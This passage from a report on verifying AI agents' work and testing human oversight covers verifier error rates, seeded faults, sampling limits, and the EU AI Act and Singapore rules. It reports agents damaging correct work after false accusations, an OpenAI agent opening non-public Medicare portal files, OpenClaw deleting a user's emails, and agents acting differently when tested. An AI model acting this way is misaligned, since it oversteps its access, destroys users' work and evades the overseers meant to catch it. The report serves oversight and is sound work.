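The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements after seeing the verdict, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had approved the car an agent picked as the cheapest used Porsche because the agent had set the search filters properly, then learned from the verifier that a cheaper one was visible in the results. Other changes may reflect automation bias, and the agreement figures can't separate these from corrections.

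The Universal Verifier's low miss rate comes partly from its design, not just from its newer model. On the in-house runs, an older verifier called WebVoyager passed 45 per cent of failed runs with its original model. Switching it to GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier, cut that to 10 per cent but raised its false alarm rate from 24 to 44 per cent. With the same model, the Universal Verifier had lower rates of both errors.

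### Judging work that answers a different request

Human labels can be wrong, so it helps to test a verifier on cases whose construction determines the right answer. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked people to write pairs of similar computer tasks and record themselves doing both. When the two instructions are swapped, each recording shows competent work that doesn't satisfy the request. After review, the benchmark had 523 correct combinations of instruction and recording and 850 wrong ones.

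GPT-5.5 with tools, the best AI judge on the 528 most difficult combinations, rejected 90.0 per cent of the wrong ones but accepted only 71.8 per cent of the correct ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, which judged the whole recording in one request, accepted 93.8 per cent of the correct ones but rejected only 61.5 per cent of the wrong ones. Tools raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy across correct and wrong combinations from 68.6 to 80.9 per cent, but lowered Qwen's from 77.6 to 70.4 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an organisation can't assume that tools will improve its judge.

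The judges were particularly weak at detecting side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the person had also published an unrequested list of changes. Abrich reports that even the best judge for this category correctly identified only 24.1 per cent of the 232 recordings with harmful side effects. It may have rejected some of the others for a different reason, but a shop told only that a refund "failed" might send the money again when the actual problem was a cancelled order.

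### People who check the wrong thing

A person can look beyond the record of a run and test anything that seems doubtful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six Python tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it was wrong and failed the supplied checks, and in two it was wrong but passed them. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

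Seventy-one of the tasks with a silent defect had a usable result. Participants got this far:

| Stage | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, making 28 in all, or 39 per cent.

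In one task, code meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Many participants ran only tests that could not expose this fault. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal it, nor did testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants produced the evidence they needed in about half of the tasks, so Dissanayake and colleagues go too far in concluding that they "never produced" it. In five of those tasks, participants failed to see what the evidence meant. Better test cases would have helped in some tasks, and help with interpreting the results in others.

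The study distinguishes three measures of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is the person's own view of how carefully and successfully they checked.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what they can be seen doing, such as running tests or reading code.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

A shop supervisor can feel sure about a refund and open every page of the order without noticing that the money went to the wrong card. A log of her clicks would show that she opened the pages, but not whether she noticed the mistake.

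Participants' confidence was a poor guide to effective oversight. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unresolved. Average confidence barely changed between the two rounds (4.17 and 4.09), although the share of defects fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Success rates also varied by task, from 8 to 75 per cent.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. They also spent longer on defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on those they didn't (5.8 minutes). But this doesn't show that more time would have helped, because finding a defect leads to extra work.

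Seeing the agent fail may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak. The tasks were also short and the defects planted, so the rates may differ in larger projects.

### When a false alarm spoils correct work

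False alarms can waste time, and they can also do harm if an agent tries to fix work that was already right. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this on 365 tasks. In each, the work was correct at the start, and then a message, file or other part of the workflow wrongly indicated that the work had caused a problem. The agent had some evidence that the work was correct but couldn't get the facts needed to settle the question. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

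The 14 models tested in Claude Code damaged the correct work in 12.5 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. In one run, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that there was no replacement and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

When a false accusation was part of the project's context, agents accepted it and did damage in 39.7 per cent of runs. The false accusations came from people, files and the agents' own supposed history, not from an automatic verifier. It is reasonable to expect a verifier's false alarm to have a similar effect, especially if the software writes it into the project's files.

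Suppose the shop checks 1,000 refunds, 50 of them wrong, using a verifier with the Universal Verifier's error rates on the in-house runs. It would reject nearly all the wrong refunds, but also 304 of the 950 good ones. If the agent then tried to correct every rejected refund and damaged one in eight of those 304, the lowest rate in the study, it would create 38 new errors. The rates come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but a verifier that seems cautious could plausibly do nearly as much harm as it prevents.

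Mao and colleagues also tested ways to limit the damage, using two models and four harnesses. With no safeguard, agents damaged the work in 41.9 per cent of runs. Instructing agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2 per cent. A gate in the harness reduced it to 11.9 per cent by blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have done no damage. The results therefore don't show whether these safeguards also stop agents from fixing real faults.

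### Testing a verifier on known cases

An organisation can test its verifier in the way that Abrich tested AppWorld's, by starting with a result that is certainly right and changing one thing at a time. On a copy of its records, the shop might use these cases:

| Test case | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| One 60-dollar refund to the original card, one accurate email, nothing else changed | Pass |
| The same refund with a differently worded but accurate email | Pass |
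| An email but no refund | Reject |
| Two 60-dollar refunds | Reject |
| The right refund, but the agent also cancelled the customer's other order | Reject |
| A faultless refund for a different customer's order | Reject |
| A refund in the ledger, but no settlement report from the bank | Unconfirmed |

The good cases are as important as the bad ones, since a program that rejected everything would catch every planted error. They should include different acceptable results, because a verifier that accepts only one will raise false alarms on the others. They also need checking. Of the 850 recordings that were supposed to be correct, Lù and colleagues excluded 327 because reviewers couldn't resolve their doubts about them.

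The shop also has to confirm that each planted error took effect, using evidence independent of both the agent's report and the verifier. If the payment service ignores a repeated request, the customer gets only one refund and the verifier should pass the run. Abrich's separate check found no extra change in 33 AppWorld runs that the verifier passed. But the check counted changes without comparing their values, so Abrich recorded these passes as "unconfirmed" instead of assuming the runs were correct.

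A verifier needs the same option. The verifier in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) has to cite checked evidence for every verdict it proposes. If it runs out of budget before settling a criterion, it marks the criterion as unmet and adds a label showing that evidence is missing. The label lets the shop check again instead of sending more money, as with the kettle refund that the bank hadn't yet paid. The verifier can accept a statement about a whole set, such as "no other order changed", only if its evidence covers the whole set.

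The evidence also has to support the particular claim. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) distinguishes an attempted action from a successful one, and a claim to have verified something from an actual check. *AgentEval* (2026) similarly examines what conclusion the available evidence supports about whether a refund agent moved money "exactly once".

After any change to the verifier, the shop should rerun all the cases, good and bad. If the verifier is an AI, the shop should run each case several times. The kappa of Rosset and colleagues' verifier varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical instructions, so a small improvement after one run could be due to chance.

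## How often should checks be repeated, and what does a clean record show?

If a shop tests its verifier and permission gate in March, the results may no longer hold in April. Someone may have given the agent's login more permissions, the payment service may have renamed a field, or the supervisor may have stopped reading the requests she approves. The shop therefore has to repeat its checks, and how often depends on how many wrong actions it can tolerate before somebody notices. Even after 300 random checks without a failure, up to 1 per cent of the agent's actions could still be wrong, and more if the checks miss some failures.

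### A schedule for the shop

Suppose the shop has grown, and its agent now takes 10,000 routine actions a day, such as updating delivery notes, as well as sending refunds and emails. A reasonable schedule might be:

| Check | When | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| End-state check against the postconditions | After every refund, deletion or email to a customer, and again when late results are due | Whether this action had the intended effect and no other |
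| Random sample of routine actions | 10 a day, chosen after the agent has acted | How often something goes wrong in work that nobody otherwise examines |
| Known cases sent through the permission gate | Every day and after every restart | Whether the gate still blocks what it should and allows what it should |
| Drill of the stop and undo functions | Every month | Whether a person can halt a running agent and restore what it changed, and how long each takes |
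| Seeded faults (known errors planted harmlessly) for the people who review | A few a week, at unpredictable times | What share of wrong actions each person catches |
| Full recheck | After any change of model, tool, instruction or permission | Whether earlier results still apply |

These intervals are only a starting point, and a shop with fewer actions or more serious risks would choose others.

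The end-state checks and the random sample cover the agent's real work. The remaining checks test the controls, which may go for weeks without a dangerous action to stop. During that time, a gate that someone has accidentally switched off looks the same from outside as a working one.

The gate's test cases, like the verifier's, should include permitted actions as well as forbidden ones. A refund of 61 dollars on a 60-dollar order should fail, and so should any refund under a permission that a manager revoked yesterday. An ordinary 60-dollar refund should go through. The test cases have to take the same path as real actions but use a test account, so that no customer loses money if the gate fails.

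For the stop drill, a clerk can start the agent on a long task in a test copy of the shop's systems, press stop halfway through and count how many more actions take effect. The owner of the deleted inbox only learned afterwards which word would have stopped her agent. For the undo drill, the clerk should restore a deleted record from the backup and cancel a pending refund.

### SI-6, a model for testing controls

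Computer security has an established model for such tests, control SI-6 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. SI-6 leaves each organisation to settle four things:

1. Which security and privacy functions it will verify.
2. When it will verify them. The options are at transitions such as startup, restart and shutdown, on the command of an authorised user, and at a set frequency.
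3. Whom the system alerts when a test fails.
4. What happens when a test reveals an anomaly, such as a shutdown, a restart or some other action the organisation has chosen.

NIST doesn't prescribe a frequency. The US Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Information Integrity (SI) Standard* (2025) requires tests of high-impact systems every seven days, as well as at startup, restart or abort and on command. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires tests at least monthly, according to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)*.

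Either interval could be too long for the shop. If the gate stops working at a random moment and the shop tests it every seven days, the agent runs without a working gate for an average of three and a half days, long enough for 35,000 routine actions. Daily tests would reduce that to an average of 5,000 actions. Software can run the cases automatically, so hourly tests might take little more effort than daily ones.

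The shop should also decide in advance what a failed test will trigger. It might suspend refunds and deletions until someone repairs the gate, but let the agent keep looking up orders. If nobody has made that decision, a busy clerk who gets an alert may leave the agent running.

SI-6 tests whether a function works as specified, not whether the specification is good enough. In Ji and colleagues' test, for example, Claude Code's auto mode worked as designed when it allowed unsafe edits inside the project folder.

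The full recheck depends on somebody knowing that something has changed. SI-7, another control in the catalogue, covers tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information. These tools can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change when a file does. The US Department of Education runs such comparisons at startup, after configuration changes and at least monthly. The shop could do the same for its agent's instructions and permission settings. It can't hash a model that runs on another company's computers, so it should record the version the provider reports and use the daily test cases to look for unannounced changes.

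### Planted threats in airport screening

Software can process the same test cases every day, but a supervisor would soon recognise them. Airports face a similar problem with the people who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, and many use a system called threat image projection. It adds a fictional threat to the image of a real bag, or shows a whole fictional bag among the real ones. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes its introduction in the United States, where the machines were to record each screener's responses for the Federal Aviation Administration to collect every three months. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the system's basic principles to earlier suggestions about radar operators and industrial inspection, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

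The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, recommends the same approach for people who oversee automated decisions. According to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the unpredictable timing of the fictional threats keeps screeners attentive, and immediate feedback on each hit or miss helps them learn. The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", short tasks such as a simulated anomaly that make the overseer recheck the system's state.

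In the shop, the software would occasionally add a fake refund with a known error to the supervisor's queue. The software must block that refund even if she approves it, notify her immediately afterwards that it was a test, and keep it out of the accounts.

Seeded faults change the supervisor's performance as well as measuring it, because they make wrong refunds more common. In the earlier example, an ideal reviewer caught 8 per cent of wrong refunds when one in 200 was wrong and 37 per cent when one in 20 was. The shop could raise the share of wrong refunds from one in 200 to about one in 20 by planting about ten faults among every 200 real refunds. The supervisor would then catch more wrong refunds, but would also stop more good ones.

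The improvement lasts only while the planting continues. If the shop plants faults for a month to measure the supervisor's catch rate and then stops, the result will probably overstate her catch rate in the months that follow. Timing within a shift also matters. EU rules let airport screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that period. Planting faults throughout the supervisor's shift would show whether she catches fewer towards the end.

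### What 300 clean checks prove

Suppose a share p of the agent's routine actions is wrong, and the shop's bookkeeper checks n of them at random. If her check catches every failure, the chance that she finds none is:

(1 − p)^n

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. With any higher failure rate, she would have found at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

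p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well once n is more than about 30. After 300 clean checks the limit is 3/300, or 1 per cent, which would mean 100 wrong actions a day. The real failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 clean checks are not enough to establish that.

If her check catches only a share s of failures, she finds one in a share p × s of the actions she examines. The same calculation then gives:

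p ≈ 3/(ns)

| Share of failures the check catches (s) | Upper limit after 300 clean checks | Wrong actions a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 200 |
| 0.136 | About 7% | About 735 |

The value 0.136 is the share of planted dangerous commands that people blocked in Anthropic's test. A bookkeeper with time to examine each action should do better, but the shop can't assume so without measuring it.

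The formula also gives the number of checks needed for a chosen limit. To show that fewer than one action in 1,000 is wrong, the shop needs 3,000 clean checks if the checks catch every error, and 6,000 if they catch half. At ten checks a day, 3,000 would take 300 days. If the postconditions are simple enough for software to test, checking every action may be easier than drawing a sample.

A sample with one failure still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. With a perfect check, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 checks. The shop shouldn't discard the bad result and start counting again. Even with a failure rate of 1 per cent, about one set of 300 checks in 20 comes back clean, so a shop that keeps starting again will eventually get a clean set by luck. A new count makes sense after the shop has fixed the cause, because the earlier checks were of a system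 that no longer exists.

### Estimating what a check misses

Seeded faults supply the value of s. The shop plants known errors among the actions the bookkeeper checks and divides the number she catches by the number planted. This estimate is itself uncertain. If she catches half of the planted faults, the approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals are:

| Faults planted | Caught | Range for s | Limit on the failure rate after 300 clean checks, using the low end of the range |
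|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 25 | 37% to 63% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | 2.5% |

Using the low end is the cautious choice, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend it when an organisation has estimated its reviewers' success rate from separate data. Because both the range and the limit can be wrong, the combined confidence is somewhat below 95 per cent. The shop can keep it at about 95 per cent by replacing the 3 in the formula with 3.7, which raises the limit for 50 planted faults from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent.

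At five planted faults a week, it takes ten weeks to plant 50 for one bookkeeper. Airports have the same difficulty. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of images that represent the threats screeners are supposed to find. It also points out that some images are harder than others, for example because of the object's angle or clutter in the bag.

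An unrepresentative set of planted faults can distort the estimate more than a small set can. Suppose the bookkeeper catches 90 per cent of wrong amounts but only 10 per cent of changes to the wrong customer's order. If four in five planted faults are wrong amounts, she will catch 74 per cent of them, and 300 clean checks will seem to show that the failure rate is at most 1.4 per cent. But if four in five of the agent's real failures involve the wrong order, she catches only 26 per cent of those, and the correct upper limit is 3.8 per cent. The shop should therefore copy its planted faults from real errors, including those that passed every check and that customers later reported, though this will still leave out any kind of error that nobody has noticed.

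The shop must also run the faults through the check whose result it wants to interpret. A supervisor's catch rate on approval prompts is a poor guide to the bookkeeper's catch rate on finished work, since the two people have different information and different amounts of time.

### When the limit doesn't hold

The 3/n formula assumes that every action had the same chance of being checked. A bookkeeper who picks the records that are easiest to read, or who samples only from office hours, learns only about those actions. A sample from the agent's log also excludes anything missing from the log, so the shop should draw the sample from the systems the agent changes.

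EDPS sensibly recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure, but the shop then needs a separate upper limit on the error rate for each group. If it makes 200 clean checks on small orders and 100 on large ones, the limits are 1.5 and 3 per cent. Neither applies to orders from abroad if the sample contained none. EDPS warns that errors affecting particular groups of people can go unnoticed in this way.

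Clustered failures also weaken the evidence. If a faulty tool update would ruin every action for a whole day, ten checks on the same day would all give the same answer. 300 checks over 30 days would then amount to only 30 independent ones, and up to 10 per cent of days could be bad. Chatrath and colleagues make the same point about cases grouped by customer, patient or site, and advise calculating uncertainty from the number of groups when cases within a group are related. They also don't count repeated runs of one test case as new cases. Running the same refund 300 times shows how consistently the agent handles that refund.

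Random samples are a poor way to find rare disasters. If one routine action in 100,000 erased a customer's whole history, this would happen about every ten days, but a sample of 300 actions would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including an erasure. The formula also counts an erased history and a misspelt delivery note equally, as one failure each. Chatrath and colleagues suggest a separate limit on the probability of severe events. The shop would do better to make the erasure impossible with a fixed limit, or to check every action that could cause it.

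Test cases and drills can mislead if they are recognisable. A supervisor may learn that planted refunds always involve customers she has never heard of, and an agent may act differently when an account's details reveal that it is a test. The random sample avoids the second problem if the shop chooses the actions after the agent has taken them, because the agent can't know which ones the shop will check.

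A clean record also applies only to the system that produced it. If the shop switched to a new model five days before the end of the month, only 50 of the 300 checks concern the new model, and its limit is 6 per cent. If an organisation sees the results and then changes the rules on which cases go to people, Chatrath and colleagues require a new evaluation on fresh cases. The old cases can show that the change fixed the errors it was meant to fix, but not how the new rules perform on other cases.

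### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Even a check that catches every failure can catch them too late, as the EDPS notes about sampling. The shop should therefore measure delay separately from the miss rate.

If a new fault makes a share p of actions wrong, and the bookkeeper makes m random checks a day that catch a share s of failures, the average wait until she finds one is:

average days to detection = 1/(m × p × s)

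With ten perfect checks a day and a failure rate of 1 per cent, she needs ten days on average to find a failure, and in that time the agent gets about 1,000 actions wrong. Her chance of detection reaches 95 per cent after about 30 days. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, she will usually find the fault while the shop can still restore the damaged records. But if her checks catch only half of the failures, the 30 days become 60, and the shop needs either to run 20 checks a day or to keep its backups longer.

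A real case from 2026 shows how the delays can add up. An internal OpenAI agent, which had the task of researching medical spending, gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, when it was already 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

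| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

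OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The documents show that it knew by 12 August at the latest, so detection took at most 54 days. The company then waited at least 29 more days before it told the agency. Better detection would have shortened only the first period, because the second depended on people deciding to report what they knew.

The Australian side had delays too. OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later in what they called a daily sweep. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. In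 July, neither organisation's incident records would have shown a problem, although the agent had already opened the files.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, but Australia still began an investigation, set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of its "extreme concern". Albanese criticised both the access and the delay in notification. Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

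For each failure it finds, the shop can record when the action happened, when somebody noticed, when the agent stopped, when staff repaired the damage and when they told the customer. It should look at the longest delays as well as the average, because a refund error lasting two months can cost more than dozens that last an hour. These figures will make detection look faster than it is, since they leave out failures nobody has found yet.

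The shop can also limit delay directly. NIST's catalogue includes a control that forbids a process from running unsupervised for longer than a set period. Supervision can come from people, timers or automatic responses. For an agent that works overnight, a timer could pause all refunds after two hours unless the earlier ones have passed their end-state checks.

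## What do laws and standards require?

A law or standard can require that controls exist, that somebody show they work, or that somebody check what the system did. The EU's AI Act, the main binding law on human oversight of AI, mainly requires that controls exist. Singapore's guidance for AI agents goes further on testing, but compliance is voluntary.

If a rule requires only that a control exist, the shop can comply by giving its supervisor an approval button, even if she presses it without looking at the refund. The shop can show that the control works only by planting wrong refunds and counting how many she stops. Somebody still has to read the ledger to find out whether a customer received 60 dollars.

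### How the AI Act joins the two kinds of control

The Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that these include some of the systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. An agent that refunds broken kettles probably isn't high-risk, but a system the shop used to choose between job applicants could well be.

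The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 covers the system's design and the measures people need to oversee it. Article 26 covers the deployer's duties, which VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) summarises. VDE is a German engineering association that also sells advice on the Act.

| Provision | What it requires |
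|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | The provider designs the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use |
| Article 14(3) | The provider builds oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both |
| Article 14(4)(a) and (c) | The system enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output |
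| Article 14(4)(b) | It enables them to remain aware of automation bias |
| Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | It enables them to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state |
| Article 14(5) | For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it |
| Article 26(1) and (2) | The deployer follows the instructions for use and assigns oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
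| Article 26(4) and (5) | The deployer uses relevant and representative input data, and suspends use if risks or malfunctions arise |

Article 14(4) requires that supervisors be "enabled" to oversee the system. A clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button give a supervisor the means to do this, whether or not she uses them. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose a suitable person, but neither article specifies what share of errors that person has to catch.

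The Act requires some evidence that oversight works. According to VDE, the provider must implement and verify its oversight measures as part of risk management, and assess them in the technical documentation. But one provider might verify a stop button only by confirming that pressing it halts the system, while another might also test whether a person notices the problem in time to press it.

The clearest call for technical controls is in Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles. It calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. Read-only access to an inbox would be such a constraint, but an instruction to "confirm before acting" would not. VDE says providers must build in these constraints, which is stronger than the recital's wording. A recital helps people interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

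### Two people for one match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act comes closest to specifying how people should combine their judgements. The deployer can act on a biometric match only if two people confirm it, so either can stop a wrong match. The second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes, which the Act doesn't guarantee.

Recital 73 allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It also suggests that automatic records of the two separate checks could be enough. Such records can show that two people pressed "confirm", but not that the second person made an independent judgement.

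The EDPS distinguishes a sequential double check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which each person decides without knowing the other's answer. A parallel check is the safer way to apply Article 14(5) because it reduces the first judgement's influence on the second, though it can't prevent errors that both people make because the two faces look alike.

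The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can do particular harm, such as the arrest of the wrong person.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

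Providers are also waiting for a standard on how to put Article 14 into engineering practice. EN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, was still under development in February 2026, according to VDE. Its planned contents include technical measures, measures for deployers, special requirements for remote biometric identification, and the skills that overseers need. VDE's list doesn't include a minimum catch rate or a required test of reviewers.

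The EU plans to harmonise the standard under the Act. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If the final standard requires only that companies train their overseers, a company could gain that presumption without measuring whether the training helped.

### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. An auditor using a checklist might ask whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected bad decisions.

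A checklist can quickly and easily reveal that a stop button is missing, but it is much less useful for showing whether people can stop the system in practice. OpenClaw, the agent that removed a researcher's emails against her wishes, apparently had a working stop command, so it would have passed a check for one, even though the researcher didn't know which word to send.

A longer checklist doesn't fully solve this. Langer and colleagues point out that auditors could add requirements indefinitely, such as particular skills for overseers or a maximum shift length. Each requirement might be sensible, but the auditor would still be inferring good oversight from the conditions around it.

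An empirical test measures performance directly, but it needs people who can design and interpret such studies. It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. For example, a supervisor's skill at finding wrong refunds is weak evidence of how well a recruiter will notice unfair rejections. A company would also have to decide whether to repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

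Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it would miss systems like OpenClaw, where the checklist gives a clear but misleading result. For actions that can cause serious or irreversible harm, testing the people and the software together would be better, even when the system meets every item on the checklist.

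An empirical test also needs a pass mark, which the Act doesn't provide. Suppose a regulator required reviewers to catch at least 80 per cent of wrong decisions. A reviewer who caught exactly 80 per cent in the long run would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 45 or more of 50 planted errors, so a score of 45 would be fairly strong evidence that a reviewer met the target. A score of 44 would be weaker evidence, because the chance of catching 44 or more would be about 10 per cent. The test would also have to include correct decisions, as a test of a verifier does.

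Some requirements are harder to turn into a score. Fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, so an auditor first has to choose one. "Awareness" of automation bias is also difficult to measure, because a person who can explain the bias correctly may still follow a wrong recommendation.

Langer and colleagues' position paper includes no trial of either method, but its argument that checklists can miss ineffective oversight fits several real cases.

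### Powers that failed in practice

The EDPS examines twelve mistaken assumptions about the oversight of automated decisions, including that overseers know what to do, have the authority to do it and share the goals of the people they are meant to protect. Many of its examples concern powers and safeguards that the AI Act also relies on, though the paper is not a legal interpretation.

Poland's employment service, for instance, used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An auditor who asked only whether advisers had the power to override would have missed these obstacles.

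Article 14(4)(c) refers to tools that help people interpret an output, but a provider can't assume that such a tool will help them reject a bad one. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

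Sometimes the overseer's employer undermines oversight. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

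These cases show that an organisation can formally grant a power and then make it hard to use. The EDPS chose them to illustrate its argument, so we can't tell from them how often oversight fails.

The EDPS also warns against using oversight to justify deploying a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable treatments in some cases, and its providers relied on doctors to notice. Many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or did not understand it well enough. Article 14(2) likewise treats oversight as an addition to the Act's other requirements, particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met them.

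### Controllability as a technical property

*ISO/IEC TS 8200* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, covers how to observe an automated AI system's state, how to transfer control of the system, and how to verify that both work. A technical specification is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

The shop's monthly stop drill could cover all three subjects if the clerk also checked that she could see which refunds the agent had already sent and take over the rest. The shop would still need to check the result of the task, because the agent might hand over control correctly after refunding the wrong order.

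### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's government launched guidance specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

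In the current version, from May and June 2026, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. It also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. The person's response can vary with the risk, from pressing a button for a simple request to editing a complicated plan or giving written reasons before deciding on a dangerous action. If nobody can be reached, the software should deny the action by default.

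IMDA also recommends testing whether these controls work. Before launch, an organisation should check whether the agent completes its tasks accurately, uses the right tools and asks for approval when required. The organisation should repeat the tests, because an agent may behave differently each time. For OpenClaw, IMDA suggests attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions block them.

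In one such test, described in an IMDA case study, the consultancy Knovel Engineering checked whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments respected limits on who could see which data. The test covered seven user accounts and four areas of the business. The testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas they weren't allowed to see, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the agent partly correct internal information to see whether it would fill in the rest. A document describing the access rules could not have shown whether the agent would disclose restricted data in either situation.

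In another case study, the business automation company Dayos divided work between people and software. It rated its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | The agent acts after the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly |
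| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between two systems | The agent proposes a repair, and an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Changing security settings | The agent doesn't handle the request |

This follows the same logic as leaving small refunds to software and large ones to the supervisor. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing system saved 121,000 dollars a year in licences, but the case study doesn't give the share of requests the agent got wrong, so readers can't tell whether the company divided the work well.

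### Measuring the reviewers

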